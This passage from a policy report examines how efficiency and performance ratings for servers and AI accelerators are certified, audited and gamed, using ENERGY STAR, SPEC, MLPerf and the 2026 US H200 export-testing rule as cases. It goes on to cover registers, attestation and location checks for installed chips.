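Every calculation so far assumes the rating is accurate. How safe that assumption is depends on who picks the equipment for the test and whether anyone checks again later. Of the schemes described, ENERGY STAR publishes the most detailed procedure. Its server label is a good example of how certification works, though most AI machines cannot earn it.

### From application to public listing

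A server maker first registers with ENERGY STAR as the brand owner, then hires a certification body, an outside company that decides whether test results meet the specification. ENERGY STAR's *Conditions and Criteria for Recognition of Certification Bodies* (2015) requires certification bodies to be accredited to ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products. Testing laboratories have a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which covers staff competence and instrument calibration. Accreditation makes it more likely that a laboratory tests correctly, but the accreditor does not check each result.

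EPA's *Standard Operating Procedure for Certification and Verification of Products* (2025) allows a certification body to accept test data from a maker's own laboratory if the body has assessed the laboratory and witnesses or supervises the testing there. This avoids shipping heavy equipment, but the maker's employees still handle the machine being tested.

The rules for SPEC CPU 2026, a processor benchmark, guard against several sources of error in power readings. The power analyser must sit directly between the electricity supply and the machine, take at least one reading a second, and have a total uncertainty of 1 per cent or better. It must have been calibrated within the past year against a more accurate instrument whose own calibration traces back to a national measurement institute. The room must be at least 18°C, and the tester may not aim extra cold air at the machine beyond normal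 data-centre practice, because cooler chips and slower fans use less power. If the machine has an internal battery, it must end each measurement with at least as much charge as it had at the start, because the analyser does not measure energy drawn from the battery.

An uncertainty of 1 per cent is small enough for comparing most servers but too large for separating the top power-supply tiers. Suppose a supply draws 1,042 watts and delivers 1,000, an efficiency of 96 per cent, which is the Titanium minimum at half load. If the input meter reads 1 per cent low, it shows about 1,032 watts, and the efficiency appears to be 96.9 per cent, above the 96.5 per cent required for Ruby.

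The laboratory's report must give the model number, the test dates, the version of the test method, and the temperature and humidity, and include photographs of the unit and the test engineer's signature. With these details, a second laboratory can repeat the test. The certification body rechecks the calculations and sends the results to EPA for the public list of certified products.

Under ENERGY STAR, a maker may publish a lower efficiency score than the laboratory measured, but not a higher one. A two-processor rack server, for example, needs a score of at least 30.4. If it scores 32 in the laboratory, the maker may report 31 but not 33. This protects buyers from exaggeration and lets a cautious maker allow for variation between units. However, the certified score can be lower than the best measured efficiency, which would be a problem for an inspector who needed an upper limit on efficiency.

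### Tests after a product goes on sale

Each year, certification bodies must retest some of the products they have certified. ENERGY STAR requires them to test at least 5 per cent of unique computer server models, half the rate for products such as refrigerators. EPA can nominate up to half of the models to be tested, and the certification body picks the rest at random. According to the Congressional Research Service, reasons for targeting a model include earlier failures, high sales and requests to check a competitor's product.

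If every model had a 5 per cent chance of selection each year, a server that stayed on the market for three years would have about a 14 per cent chance of a second test. A seller who was sure to fail that test would still have a six-in-seven chance of keeping the label, so the penalty would have to be about seven times the profit from a false claim to deter it.

The certification body buys sealed test units from shops or online sellers where it can, and an independent laboratory in North America normally tests them. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Product Certification Directive 2011-06* allows the certification body to take units from the production line only when buying from a shelf or warehouse isn't feasible. Large AI servers would often fall under this exception, because makers build many of them to order. A maker who knows which unit will be tested could prepare it, so the random selection would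 have to happen late, ideally from units already packed for a customer.

If a unit fails, the certification body has 20 business days from the laboratory's report to issue its final report, and two more to notify EPA's enforcement staff. It must tell EPA before it tells the maker. EPA can then order the body to withdraw the certification of the failed model and others in the same family.

Losing a voluntary label can reduce a company's sales, but it carries no fine. Mandatory US efficiency standards for appliances carry civil penalties, which can take a long time to enforce. In February 2024 the Department of Energy (DOE) penalised Friedrich, an air conditioner maker, for breaking testing and certification rules. It sued the company over the matter in March 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Does Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift* (2026). The law firm notes little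 public sign of enforcement in the previous 14 months.

Makers pay for the certification bodies' surveillance tests, which sample products at random. DOE runs a second set with public money and targets products with a history of failure, new technologies and categories with known problems. Random tests show how common false claims are, while targeted tests usually find more of them for the same money.

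### Review by competitors

MLPerf relies on rival submitters to check results instead of an outside laboratory. For energy results, they can examine the measurement set-up, power logs in a common format and an explanation of any estimates. Tschand and colleagues list being "driven and audited by the industry" among the method's requirements. Many of these researchers work for companies that submit results, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Intel, so the people who write the rules know how results can be manipulated but also have a commercial interest in them.

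MLCommons adds some automatic checks for inference. One test compares answers from the timed run with those from the separate accuracy run, to catch a system that gives worse answers when timed. Another sends the same query repeatedly, to catch a system that reuses stored answers. The inference rules also provide for up to two audits per round, one of a randomly chosen submission and one of a submission that the review committee can choose. With two dozen submitters, each has about a 4 per cent chance of being randomly audited in a round, so most of the deterrence must come from rivals reading each other's code.

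SPEC relies even more on the tester. In its rules for the 2026 processor benchmark, SPEC assumes that the tester "is honest" and states that it has no independent auditor. Companies can publish results without review, but any SPEC member can demand the raw data behind a public claim. The company has ten working days to supply the data, which then become public, so a rival can point out, for example, that a record score needed twice as many chips.

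The table compares who does what in the three main schemes.

| | 80 PLUS | ENERGY STAR servers | MLPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | Programme's test laboratory | Recognised laboratory, sometimes the maker's own | Submitter |
| Equipment for first test | From the maker | Usually from the maker | Submitter's own |
| Who reviews the result | Programme | Certification body | Other submitters |
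| Further checks | Buyers can look up certificates | Yearly tests of at least 5 per cent of models | Audits of a few inference results |

Peer review works best when several companies compete for the same customers. If one state-owned company made all of a country's AI chips and sold them only at home, no rival would have both the knowledge and the access to challenge its results.

### Fifteen certificates for products that did not exist

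Before 2011, ENERGY STAR mostly relied on manufacturers' own claims about their products. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, tested this system between June 2009 and March 2010. Its investigators invented four companies, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and applied for labels for 20 fictitious products (GAO 2010, *Energy Star Program*).

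All four fake companies became ENERGY STAR partners within two weeks, and no official called or visited them. Of their 20 products, 15 were certified, two were refused and three had received no answer when the investigation ended. Officials approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. They also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, probably because an automatic system checked the efficiency figures and nobody read the description. The website for a room air cleaner showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it.

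Even suspicious figures drew little scrutiny. The investigators claimed that a dehumidifier was 20 per cent more efficient than the best one on the list. An official asked whether this was right, and approved the product after they confirmed it by email.

Only four of the 20 products needed confirmation from an independent third party. Officials refused two of them, a fluorescent bulb and a ventilating fan, after following up on that requirement. They accepted the company's word that the third, the air cleaner, met a safety standard. They did not respond to the fourth, a string of lights with results from an invented laboratory. Of the other 16 products, officials approved 14 and refused none.

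This is strong evidence about the application process, but GAO chose the products itself, so the 15 out of 20 is not an estimate of how many real labels were false. GAO also did not test the programme's later checks, which sometimes worked. In January 2010, for example, Haier agreed to repair four freezer models that used more energy than it had reported, in a case that competitors started. But competitors can only test a product once it is on sale, and by then customers may have bought it.

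The rules were quickly reformed, and since 2011 makers have needed certification from a recognised body, based on data from a recognised laboratory. DOE (2013) explains that the certification bodies and DOE would also test products already on the market. Anyone seeking a rating for a fake product, such as a petrol-powered alarm clock, would now have to send it to a laboratory to be photographed. Real products that behave differently in the test are a harder problem.

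### Software written for the test

GAO noted that *Consumer Reports* and DOE's inspector general had already found that appliance makers could use computer controls to manipulate energy tests. Computer benchmarks are even more vulnerable to this because the test is a program that anyone can study in advance.

In February 2024 SPEC ruled against an optimisation in Intel's compiler, the software that turns code into processor instructions. One test in SPEC CPU 2017 converts documents between formats. SPEC found that the compiler used advance knowledge of that test's code and data to make a change with "narrow applicability". It stopped publishing new results that used the optimisation and attached a note to the old ones. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* puts the number of results with notes at more than 2,600. SPEC kept them in its database for historical reference,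 so "invalidates" is a little strong.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* shows the effect by comparing two servers with almost identical processor cores. The newer server, which had faster chips and a later compiler without the optimisation, was faster on nine of the ten tests but clearly slower on the document test. The comparison covers only one pair of machines, from different makers, but the result is hard to explain any other way.

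The website estimates that the optimisation raised overall scores by a single-digit percentage. The overall score is a geometric mean, so one test out of ten must run about 63 per cent faster to raise it by 5 per cent (1.05 to the tenth power is 1.63). A buyer whose work did not resemble that test would have got none of the gain.

The correction also came late. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) found the notes on results from a 2022 version of the compiler but not on the newer results it sampled. Intel had apparently removed the optimisation before SPEC published its ruling, and by then customers had been buying the affected servers.

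SPEC's 2026 rules define such a "benchmark special" in more detail. For example, they ban a method if it recognises the benchmark by name or contains parts of the benchmark's code. A company can defend a method by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75 per cent, comparing the medians of ten runs with and without it. This test is fairly easy to pass. A method that made the benchmark 60 per cent faster and one such program 2 per cent faster could pass, unless SPEC had evidence that the method was designed around the benchmark.

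The rules also bar a system from carrying what it has learned about a particular program from one run to the next. Otherwise, in an extreme case SPEC describes, a system could recognise the program and its inputs and print the answer it gave last time.

### False badges and selected samples

Accurate laboratory testing doesn't prevent sellers from using false labels. Some have put 80 PLUS badges on uncertified power supplies, and the review site Hardware Secrets was reporting on such fakes by 2010. Others have used names such as "85 Plus" and "90 Plus", for which no official programme exists. Buyers can catch both by looking for the model in the public list, which has a downloadable certificate for each entry.

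A company that resells another maker's power supply under its own name needs a new certificate, and some resellers have exaggerated the wattage on the label. If a reseller labels a supply that can deliver only 500 watts as a 650-watt model, it cannot supply the 650 watts required for a test at 100 per cent load. The original certificate is accurate, but it applies to a different wattage rating.

Makers can also send the laboratory hand-picked units. There is little evidence of how often they do, but it can greatly increase their chance of passing. Suppose a maker's power supplies average 95.7 per cent efficiency at half load, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Only about one in 15 reaches the 96 per cent that Titanium requires. If the maker measures 50 and sends the best, that unit has about a 97 per cent chance of passing at that load. A unit bought at random for a surveillance test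 would fail 93 per cent of the time, so even a very small random sample is a good defence against this kind of cheating.

### How many units to test

An inspector needs a larger sample when only a few units are bad, such as when checking whether a few accelerators in a warehouse are faster than their rating.

If a fraction *p* of a large stock is bad and the inspector picks *n* units at random, the chance of missing every bad one is:

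Chance of missing all = (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the inspector needs this to be 0.05 or less, which gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If 5 per cent of units are bad, a tester needs a random sample of 59 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad unit. If 1 per cent are bad, the tester needs 299. Dividing 3 by the fraction of bad units gives close estimates of 60 and 300.

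Once a stock is large, its size makes little difference to how many chips an inspector has to test. In a warehouse of 10,000 chips, 100 of them bad, the inspector still has to test 294 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad one. The number falls for small stocks, to 95 if there are 100 chips and one is bad.

If 59 units all pass, the inspector can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the stock is bad. But if 1 per cent were bad, which is 1,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, 59 tests would find at least one of them only 45 per cent of the time.

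The formula also assumes that the selection is random and the test never misses a bad unit. If the operator chooses the units, the formula doesn't hold, however many are tested. If the test catches a bad unit only 80 per cent of the time, the inspector has to multiply *p* by 0.8, and the sample for a stock with 5 per cent bad units rises from 59 to 74. No sample is large enough if the test can never catch a bad unit, which is a serious possibility when the inspector is looking for chips that are secretly faster than their rating.

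### Why a maximum is harder to prove

Unlike ordinary sellers, exporters near a legal limit and operators being monitored gain by understating performance. An inspector therefore needs an upper bound on performance, but the schemes described above are good at establishing a lower bound.

One fast run proves that a chip can reach a given speed, but even many slow runs can't prove that it is unable to go faster. A slow result might come from old software, a low power limit or a badly chosen workload, and the tester may never learn which. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, could even recognise a well-known benchmark and slow the chip down for it, whereas Intel's compiler recognised a benchmark and sped it up.

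Current test rules mostly lean towards caution, which is right for buyers. A test meant to set an upper bound would have to lean the other way:

| Choice | Test for buyers | Test for an upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Which run counts | SPEC takes the median of three or the slower of two | The fastest |
| Which software | SPEC bars experimental methods | Anything that performs the full amount of arithmetic |
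| Which unit | A typical one, bought at random | The best of a large random sample |
| Cooling | Normal data-centre conditions | The best that an operator could install |
| Published value | ENERGY STAR accepts one worse than the measurement | The best measurement, plus a margin |

Even with these changes, the result would only be the highest speed anyone had reached so far. To find the chip's actual maximum speed, an inspector has to look at how the maker built it.

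Checking a rating naturally starts with the chip's design documents. An accelerator's arithmetic units come in repeated blocks, and its peak speed is the number of blocks times the operations each can do per clock cycle times the clock speed. The invented accelerator from earlier sections could have 100 blocks that each do 5,000 16-bit operations per cycle at 2 gigahertz, which gives its peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. Suppose its design documents also show ten spare blocks that the maker has switched off, and circuits that can run at 2.3 gigahertz. With all the blocks running at that speed, the chip could do 110 × 5,000 × 2.3 × 10^9, or about 1.27 × 10^15 FLOP/s. This is 27 per cent above its datasheet peak, and no test of the chip as sold would reveal it.

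The documents should also cover every number format the chip supports. A chip with an undocumented 4-bit mode could have a much higher rate than the one on its certificate, and a laboratory that tested only the published formats would not find that mode.

A maker that wanted to understate performance could also hand over false documents, so inspectors would need to check them against the product. A laboratory can open a few randomly chosen chips, photograph the silicon under a microscope and count the repeated blocks. This destroys the chips, but the speed tests can use different ones. It is much harder to tell from a photograph whether a block works, so a cautious inspector would count every block as usable unless the maker could show that the block had been permanently disabled, for example by blowing a fuse on the chip.

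Limits set in firmware deserve much less trust. Chips normally accept only firmware that their maker has cryptographically signed, which stops most customers from changing it. But the maker can sign a new version at any time, and a government may be able to make a domestic company do so. A certificate could name the exact firmware version it covers, but unless somebody can verify which version a chip is running, it is safest to assume the limit isn't there.

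Software limits on a chip's performance can easily fail. In 2021 Nvidia sold the RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia released a test version of its driver that accidentally removed the limiter. An inspector who measured the card's mining speed in February would have recorded about half the speed it could reach in March.

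Accidents like this are a good reason to have experts try to break a limit before anyone relies on it. The laboratory could give an outside team the design documents, several chips and a few months, and pay a bonus for each new speed record above the maker's claimed limit. Any such record would show that the claim is false, but how convincing a failed attempt is depends on the team's skill, access and motivation.

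The certificate could then give two numbers, the fastest speed anyone has reached and the highest speed the design allows. For Nvidia's A100 at 16 bits, matrix tests by Kimpson and colleagues would supply a lower figure of 247 trillion operations per second, and the datasheet's 312 trillion could serve as the upper one until somebody checked the design. An inspector trying to rule out a large training run should use the higher number, while a customer deciding what to buy would care more about the lower one.

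A chip's maximum efficiency is harder to establish than its maximum speed. Counting blocks gives the maximum number of operations per second, but the energy for each operation also depends on voltage, data and the individual chip's quality. The laboratory would have to rely more on experts trying to beat the best measured efficiency, and then add a safety margin. Inspectors would use the resulting figure to estimate the most computation a metered amount of energy could have produced. A 20 per cent margin would raise that estimate by 20 per cent, making it harder to show that an operator stayed under a limit.

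## Independent testing under the US rule on H200 exports

A US export rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 requires an independent laboratory to confirm that chips of the Nvidia H200 class are no faster than the exporter claims before they can be exported to China. Schemes for buyers check the opposite, that a product is at least as good as its rating.

### What exporters have to show

Until January, officials reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally refuse. For chips below the rule's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, the Bureau of Industry and Security now decides case by case. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (Goldstein, Sandberg-Zakian et al., 2026) points out that the change covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan,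 so an exporter who wants a licence has to bring the chips into the United States first.

Applicants must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from American customers, and that the chips are not for military use. They must also describe how the buyer will guard the chips and screen its own customers, and list any remote users in China, Russia and six other places.

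Exports of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The regulation measures both totals in TPP, so it already uses a performance score to count hardware. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says exporters may count units instead. The two methods give the same limit for identical chips. But if officials accepted a version with half the TPP as the same model, each chip would use half as much of the TPP allowance, and China could buy twice as many, perhaps with full memory bandwidth.

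Applicants report five technical figures for each chip. The H200 values here come from Nvidia's datasheet, with TPP calculated as before:

| Figure | H200 | Limit in the rule | Named for the laboratory to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | below 21,000 | yes |
| Total memory bandwidth | 4,800 GB/s | below 6,500 GB/s | yes |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1,028 GB/s | none | yes |
| Memory inside the chip package | 141 GB | none | yes |
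| Peak power at maximum TPP | up to 700 W | none | no |

If any of these figures has changed since the chip's launch or an earlier shipment, the applicant must explain why.

### What the laboratory does

The laboratory reviews every shipment before it leaves the country. It can choose a representative sample to test instead of testing every chip. It then certifies that the chips match the exporter's description and that the four figures are "at or below" those in the application. The exporter sends this certificate to the Bureau before shipping the chips.

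The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, may control it. The laboratory may not own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, or gain anything from the export beyond its fee. The Bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time, for any reason. The exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it names a replacement.

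The rule is stricter in some ways than the schemes for buyers. It requires a test of every shipment, whereas those schemes retest only a small share of products. The laboratory also chooses the sample, which makes it much harder for an exporter to submit hand-picked chips.

The rule does not specify a sample size or test method, or require laboratories to be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. One laboratory could run several chips in a full server for a day while another only read the specifications off two chips, and both could issue a certificate. The Bureau published the rule without a public comment period, so chip makers and laboratories had no formal chance to raise such problems beforehand.

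The exporter also hires the laboratory and passes on its certificate. Unlike ENERGY STAR's procedure, the rule does not require laboratories to report failed tests to the government, so an exporter could take a failed batch to a second laboratory and submit only the favourable result. If this were discovered, the exporter would risk penalties for a false application.

### Measuring a theoretical peak

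TPP is a theoretical figure, so a laboratory can't measure it directly with a speed test. In the tests by Kimpson and colleagues described earlier, an A100 reached 79 per cent of its advertised 16-bit speed. If a laboratory's software reached the same percentage on H200-class chips, a chip with a true TPP of 20,000 would measure about 15,800 and pass as an H200. One with a true TPP of 26,500 would measure just under the legal limit of 21,000.

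A laboratory could get around this by buying several H200s from American resellers, running the same program on them and on the export sample, and comparing the results. If H200s differ in speed as little as those A100s differed in energy use, a modified chip 26 per cent faster would stand out. Matching results would show that China was getting the same product as American customers, though they would not prove the H200's maximum speed.

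A test would easily catch a newer model, such as the B200, sold under the H200's name. Even a test that reached only 80 per cent of the B200's memory bandwidth would measure about 6,400 GB/s, a third more than the H200's rating. Testing only a sample might miss a few swapped chips in a large batch.

The rule does not list peak power among the figures the laboratory must check, though its general requirement to confirm a chip's "technical capabilities and functions" might cover it. An exporter has no obvious reason to misstate peak power, since no limit depends on it, but the figure would matter to an inspector who later wanted to estimate computation from an electricity meter. If an exporter reported 700 watts for a chip that needed only 600, the chip's peak efficiency would be 17 per cent higher than the application implied. The laboratory would probably run the chip at full speed anyway,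 so measuring its power would take little extra work.

### From licences to deliveries

By December 2025 Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at around $27,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Chip Exports To China With Some Conditions*. In May 2026, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that the US had cleared ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but that Nvidia had delivered none. The US commerce secretary blamed Beijing, saying it was blocking purchases to protect Chinese chip makers, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*.

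On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. But *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that most of the licensed chips were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

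The Financial Express article *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, equivalent to about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each. Sales in the previous quarter were less than half as large, so the two quarters together would account for at most about 130,000 chips. Nvidia may not have counted some of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the estimate may be too high. If 600,000 chips did arrive under these licences, American laboratories should have reviewed every shipment.

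On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, but she gave no reason.

Two days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) announced the release of licence records. Exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau had approved more than 879,000. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* notes that the records list the approved orders as "not shipped", so the records are not evidence of deliveries.

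The records also suggest that approvals may exceed the volume cap. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated in January that AMD had sold MI325Xs with as much computing power as 97,000 H200s, and that about 85 per cent of such sales were to American customers. On those figures, the cap would let AMD export about 31,000 MI325Xs. But Hindustan Times reports approvals of about 75,000 AMD chips each for a ByteDance subsidiary, a Tencent subsidiary and DiDi, or about 225,000 in total, roughly seven times the estimated cap.

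This comparison could be well off, because AMD may have sold many more chips in the United States than CNAS estimated and because it is unclear which AMD chips the licences cover. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* says they were MI325Xs, but Eastland and Ford say in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the records did not specify the chips. The cap depends on the exporter's figures for American sales, which the laboratory has no role in checking.

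As of late November 2026, neither the Bureau nor the exporters appear to have published the names of the laboratories, a test method or any report of a failed batch. Officials should know which laboratories took part, because exporters have to name them. The lack of public results does not mean that the tests didn't happen, since licence records are normally confidential and the committee's chairman had to use a special legal power to release these ones. But without published results, outsiders cannot judge how thorough the testing was.

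### Why the test has to take place in the United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) justifies the rule by saying that independent testing verifies a product's "performance and security". The rule supports only the claim about performance, since the figures it names for the laboratory all concern performance and it does not mention checking firmware or looking for hidden functions. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), a summary by the law firm Willkie, describes the purpose more narrowly, as ensuring that only chips within the technical limits leave the country.

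Several analysts see a second purpose in the testing requirement. The day after the Bureau issued the rule, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent import tariff that covers the H200 and the MI325X. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips that enter the country for testing are imports, so the government can charge the tariff on them before they go to China. CNAS considers this a plausible reason for the requirement, alongside independent verification. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, state outright that the Bureau required the chips to pass through the US so that the tariff would apply. The think tank IAPS warns in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* that a court might strike down the arrangement.

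The tariff explains why the test takes place in the United States better than technical need does. A laboratory in Taiwan could run the same programs, and few people doubt the specifications of a chip that Nvidia already sells openly. Testing in the United States still has some value, because American officials can visit the laboratory more easily and the exporter has less opportunity to swap chips between the test and the border.

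The tariff also gives the US government a financial interest in the sales. At $27,000 a chip, it would collect about $6,750 on each. The rule bars laboratories from benefiting from the export beyond their fees, but the government, which can disqualify laboratories, benefits from every sale. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. That report concerns licences, though, and there is no public evidence that anyone pressed a laboratory.

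Sending the chips through the United States for testing probably also made them less attractive in China. According to Engadget, the Chinese government was reportedly worried that this detour could leave them with hidden vulnerabilities. An American certificate would do little to ease that worry, since the rule excludes Chinese-controlled laboratories and gives the buyer no right to attend the test. There are no public reports of tampering, and Beijing also wanted to protect its own chip makers, so it is hard to say how much the worry affected its decisions.

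### How much the test adds

Supporters and critics of the rule mostly disagree about whether selling these chips to China helps American industry more than it helps a rival. Nvidia called the rule a "thoughtful balance", but that comment was about the whole policy, not specifically the laboratory test.

Many of the critics' objections also concern the rule's other conditions. CNAS calls the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable" and includes testing among them, but its detailed arguments are about supply and who will use the chips. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, argues that the rule creates "a false sense of security", partly because officials would struggle to prove that an exporter had knowingly certified something false. That difficulty is a strong objection to relying on promises about factory capacity or a buyer's customers, but it matters less for a chip's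 memory bandwidth, which a second laboratory could remeasure.

Testing is the only condition that the rule assigns to somebody with no stake in the sale. It is probably the most reliable condition, but it covers the facts that Nvidia had the least reason to lie about. Most of the uncertainty is about the buyer. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarises a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, an approved company whose listed address was an empty building near Beijing. Its owners had ties to an investment firm under US restrictions, and two analysts suspected that it was a front. Testing the chips meant for New Matrix would not have shown who would use them.

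The certificate also doesn't cover how many chips a buyer will use together. A company that used its full allowance of 75,000 H200s in one cluster at 40 per cent utilisation could do 10^26 FLOP of 16-bit training in about 39 days. That equals the threshold in California's law on frontier AI, even though every chip would be within the export limits.

The US has little control over the chips after delivery. IAPS notes that the H200 has no remote off switch, and that a threat to stop future sales would not worry a buyer that already had all the chips it needed. The rule restricts remote access by military users, but a Chinese cloud company would have to enforce that restriction on its own customers. Tang and Tran expect the controls' effectiveness to depend less on how strict the written conditions are than on whether anyone can audit compliance inside China.

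The laboratory's work could still help with such an audit. An inspector who trusted the certificate could start from a confirmed peak speed for each chip, and would then need to know the number of chips and how long they had run. To use the certificate this way, the inspector would have to show that the installed chips came from a tested batch. The rule does not require the certificate to list serial numbers, so the certificate alone might not be enough to show this.

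## Checking installed hardware and using ratings in agreements

A certificate describes hardware as it was on the day of the test. Afterwards the operator can change how the chips run, what connects them and how many there are. An inspector relying on the rating has to check that it still applies.

### What changes after the test

The easiest changes need only software. New firmware can alter a chip's clock speed and voltage, and therefore its efficiency, and an operator can change the power limit with one command. In announcing its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia advises operators to watch for drivers, firmware and start-up settings that differ between machines, and for faulty links and hot spots. These problems also occur in data centres run by honest operators, so a cluster that no longer matches its certificate is only weak evidence of cheating.

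Memory is harder to change on data-centre accelerators, because it is inside the chip package. On gaming cards it sits on the circuit board, and workshops in China have rebuilt Nvidia's RTX 4090 with 48 gigabytes instead of 24. Better cooling can also raise a chip's sustained speed if heat was limiting it.

Changes to the cluster as a whole matter more. Faster cables and switches can turn a room of loosely connected servers into a good training cluster without changing any chip's total processing performance (TPP). An operator who adds 200 eight-chip servers to a cluster of 10,000 chips raises its peak speed by 16 per cent, but each chip's certificate remains correct.

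### Registers and inspections

The basic defence against added or missing chips is a register of serial numbers, which lists each chip's model, owner and location. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one. A register isn't proof by itself, but inspectors can check the chips they find against it. It would also close the gap in the US rule on H200 exports, which does not require the laboratory's certificate to identify individual chips.

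Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately, because they need the host's permission but no new technology. Inspectors would visit each data centre, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. This would confirm that the declared chips are present, but not how the operator used them or whether there are more chips elsewhere.

An operator could also relabel chips and show them at two sites on different days. Inspectors can prevent this by visiting both sites at once, or by checking each chip's identity electronically.

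It also matters who counts the chips. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one" of its processors at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for suspected smuggling. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. Later in November 2026, the US Commerce Department still put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Nvidia's count may have been accurate, but a seller's count of its customer's chips evidently did not settle the matter.

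### Attestation

Attestation lets a chip prove its identity and which firmware it is running with a cryptographic signature. In Nvidia's version, a program on the server requests measurements of the chip's firmware and settings. The chip signs them with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia. A service run by Nvidia then compares the measurements with the expected values for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence runs this check daily or on request.

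Passing an attestation check shows that a genuine chip was running known firmware at the time. An inspector can use this to confirm that the chip still runs the firmware version named on its certificate. Attestation does not measure the chip's speed or identify the work it is doing, and it does not detect chips whose owners never enrol them.

Attestation is in commercial use, but with gaps. Fleet Intelligence became generally available in 2026, but it attests only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It could not attest the H200, which the US has licensed for China, because that chip belongs to the earlier Hopper generation. Hopper chips are capable of attestation, since Intel's own service supports it for the H100 (Intel, 2026). Whole racks are harder to attest, and in the abstract of a talk at CC Summit (2026), a conference on secure computing, Nvidia describes it as a challenge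 to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

Scher and Thiergart consider the private key the main weak point. A state that extracted the key from a chip could have another computer answer in the chip's place. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues think insecure chips might need to be replaced, but that on-chip checks could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method they examined.

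A more basic objection for a rival government would be that Nvidia makes the chip, decides which firmware counts as good and runs the service that checks it. China has little reason to accept that, and the US would have little reason to accept the same arrangement from Huawei. Intel's service involves a second company, but that company is also American.

One remedy is for both governments to run their own checking services and examine the firmware's source code. They could build the firmware themselves and see whether they get the same expected values. Makers would worry about trade secrets, but they could let inspectors read the code in a secure room, on computers that never leave it.

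### How well a chip can report its location

The same software can estimate where a chip is by timing its replies to servers in known places. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within two milliseconds of contacting it, the chip can be at most about 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as the chip's key is still secret.

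Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. This is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to show that H200s held in Hong Kong have stayed there, because most of Hong Kong is within 20 miles of the mainland. Scher and Thiergart point out that the imprecision has one advantage for a treaty, which is that a state could let its chips report a general location without revealing the exact building.

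### Seals, network taps and test runs

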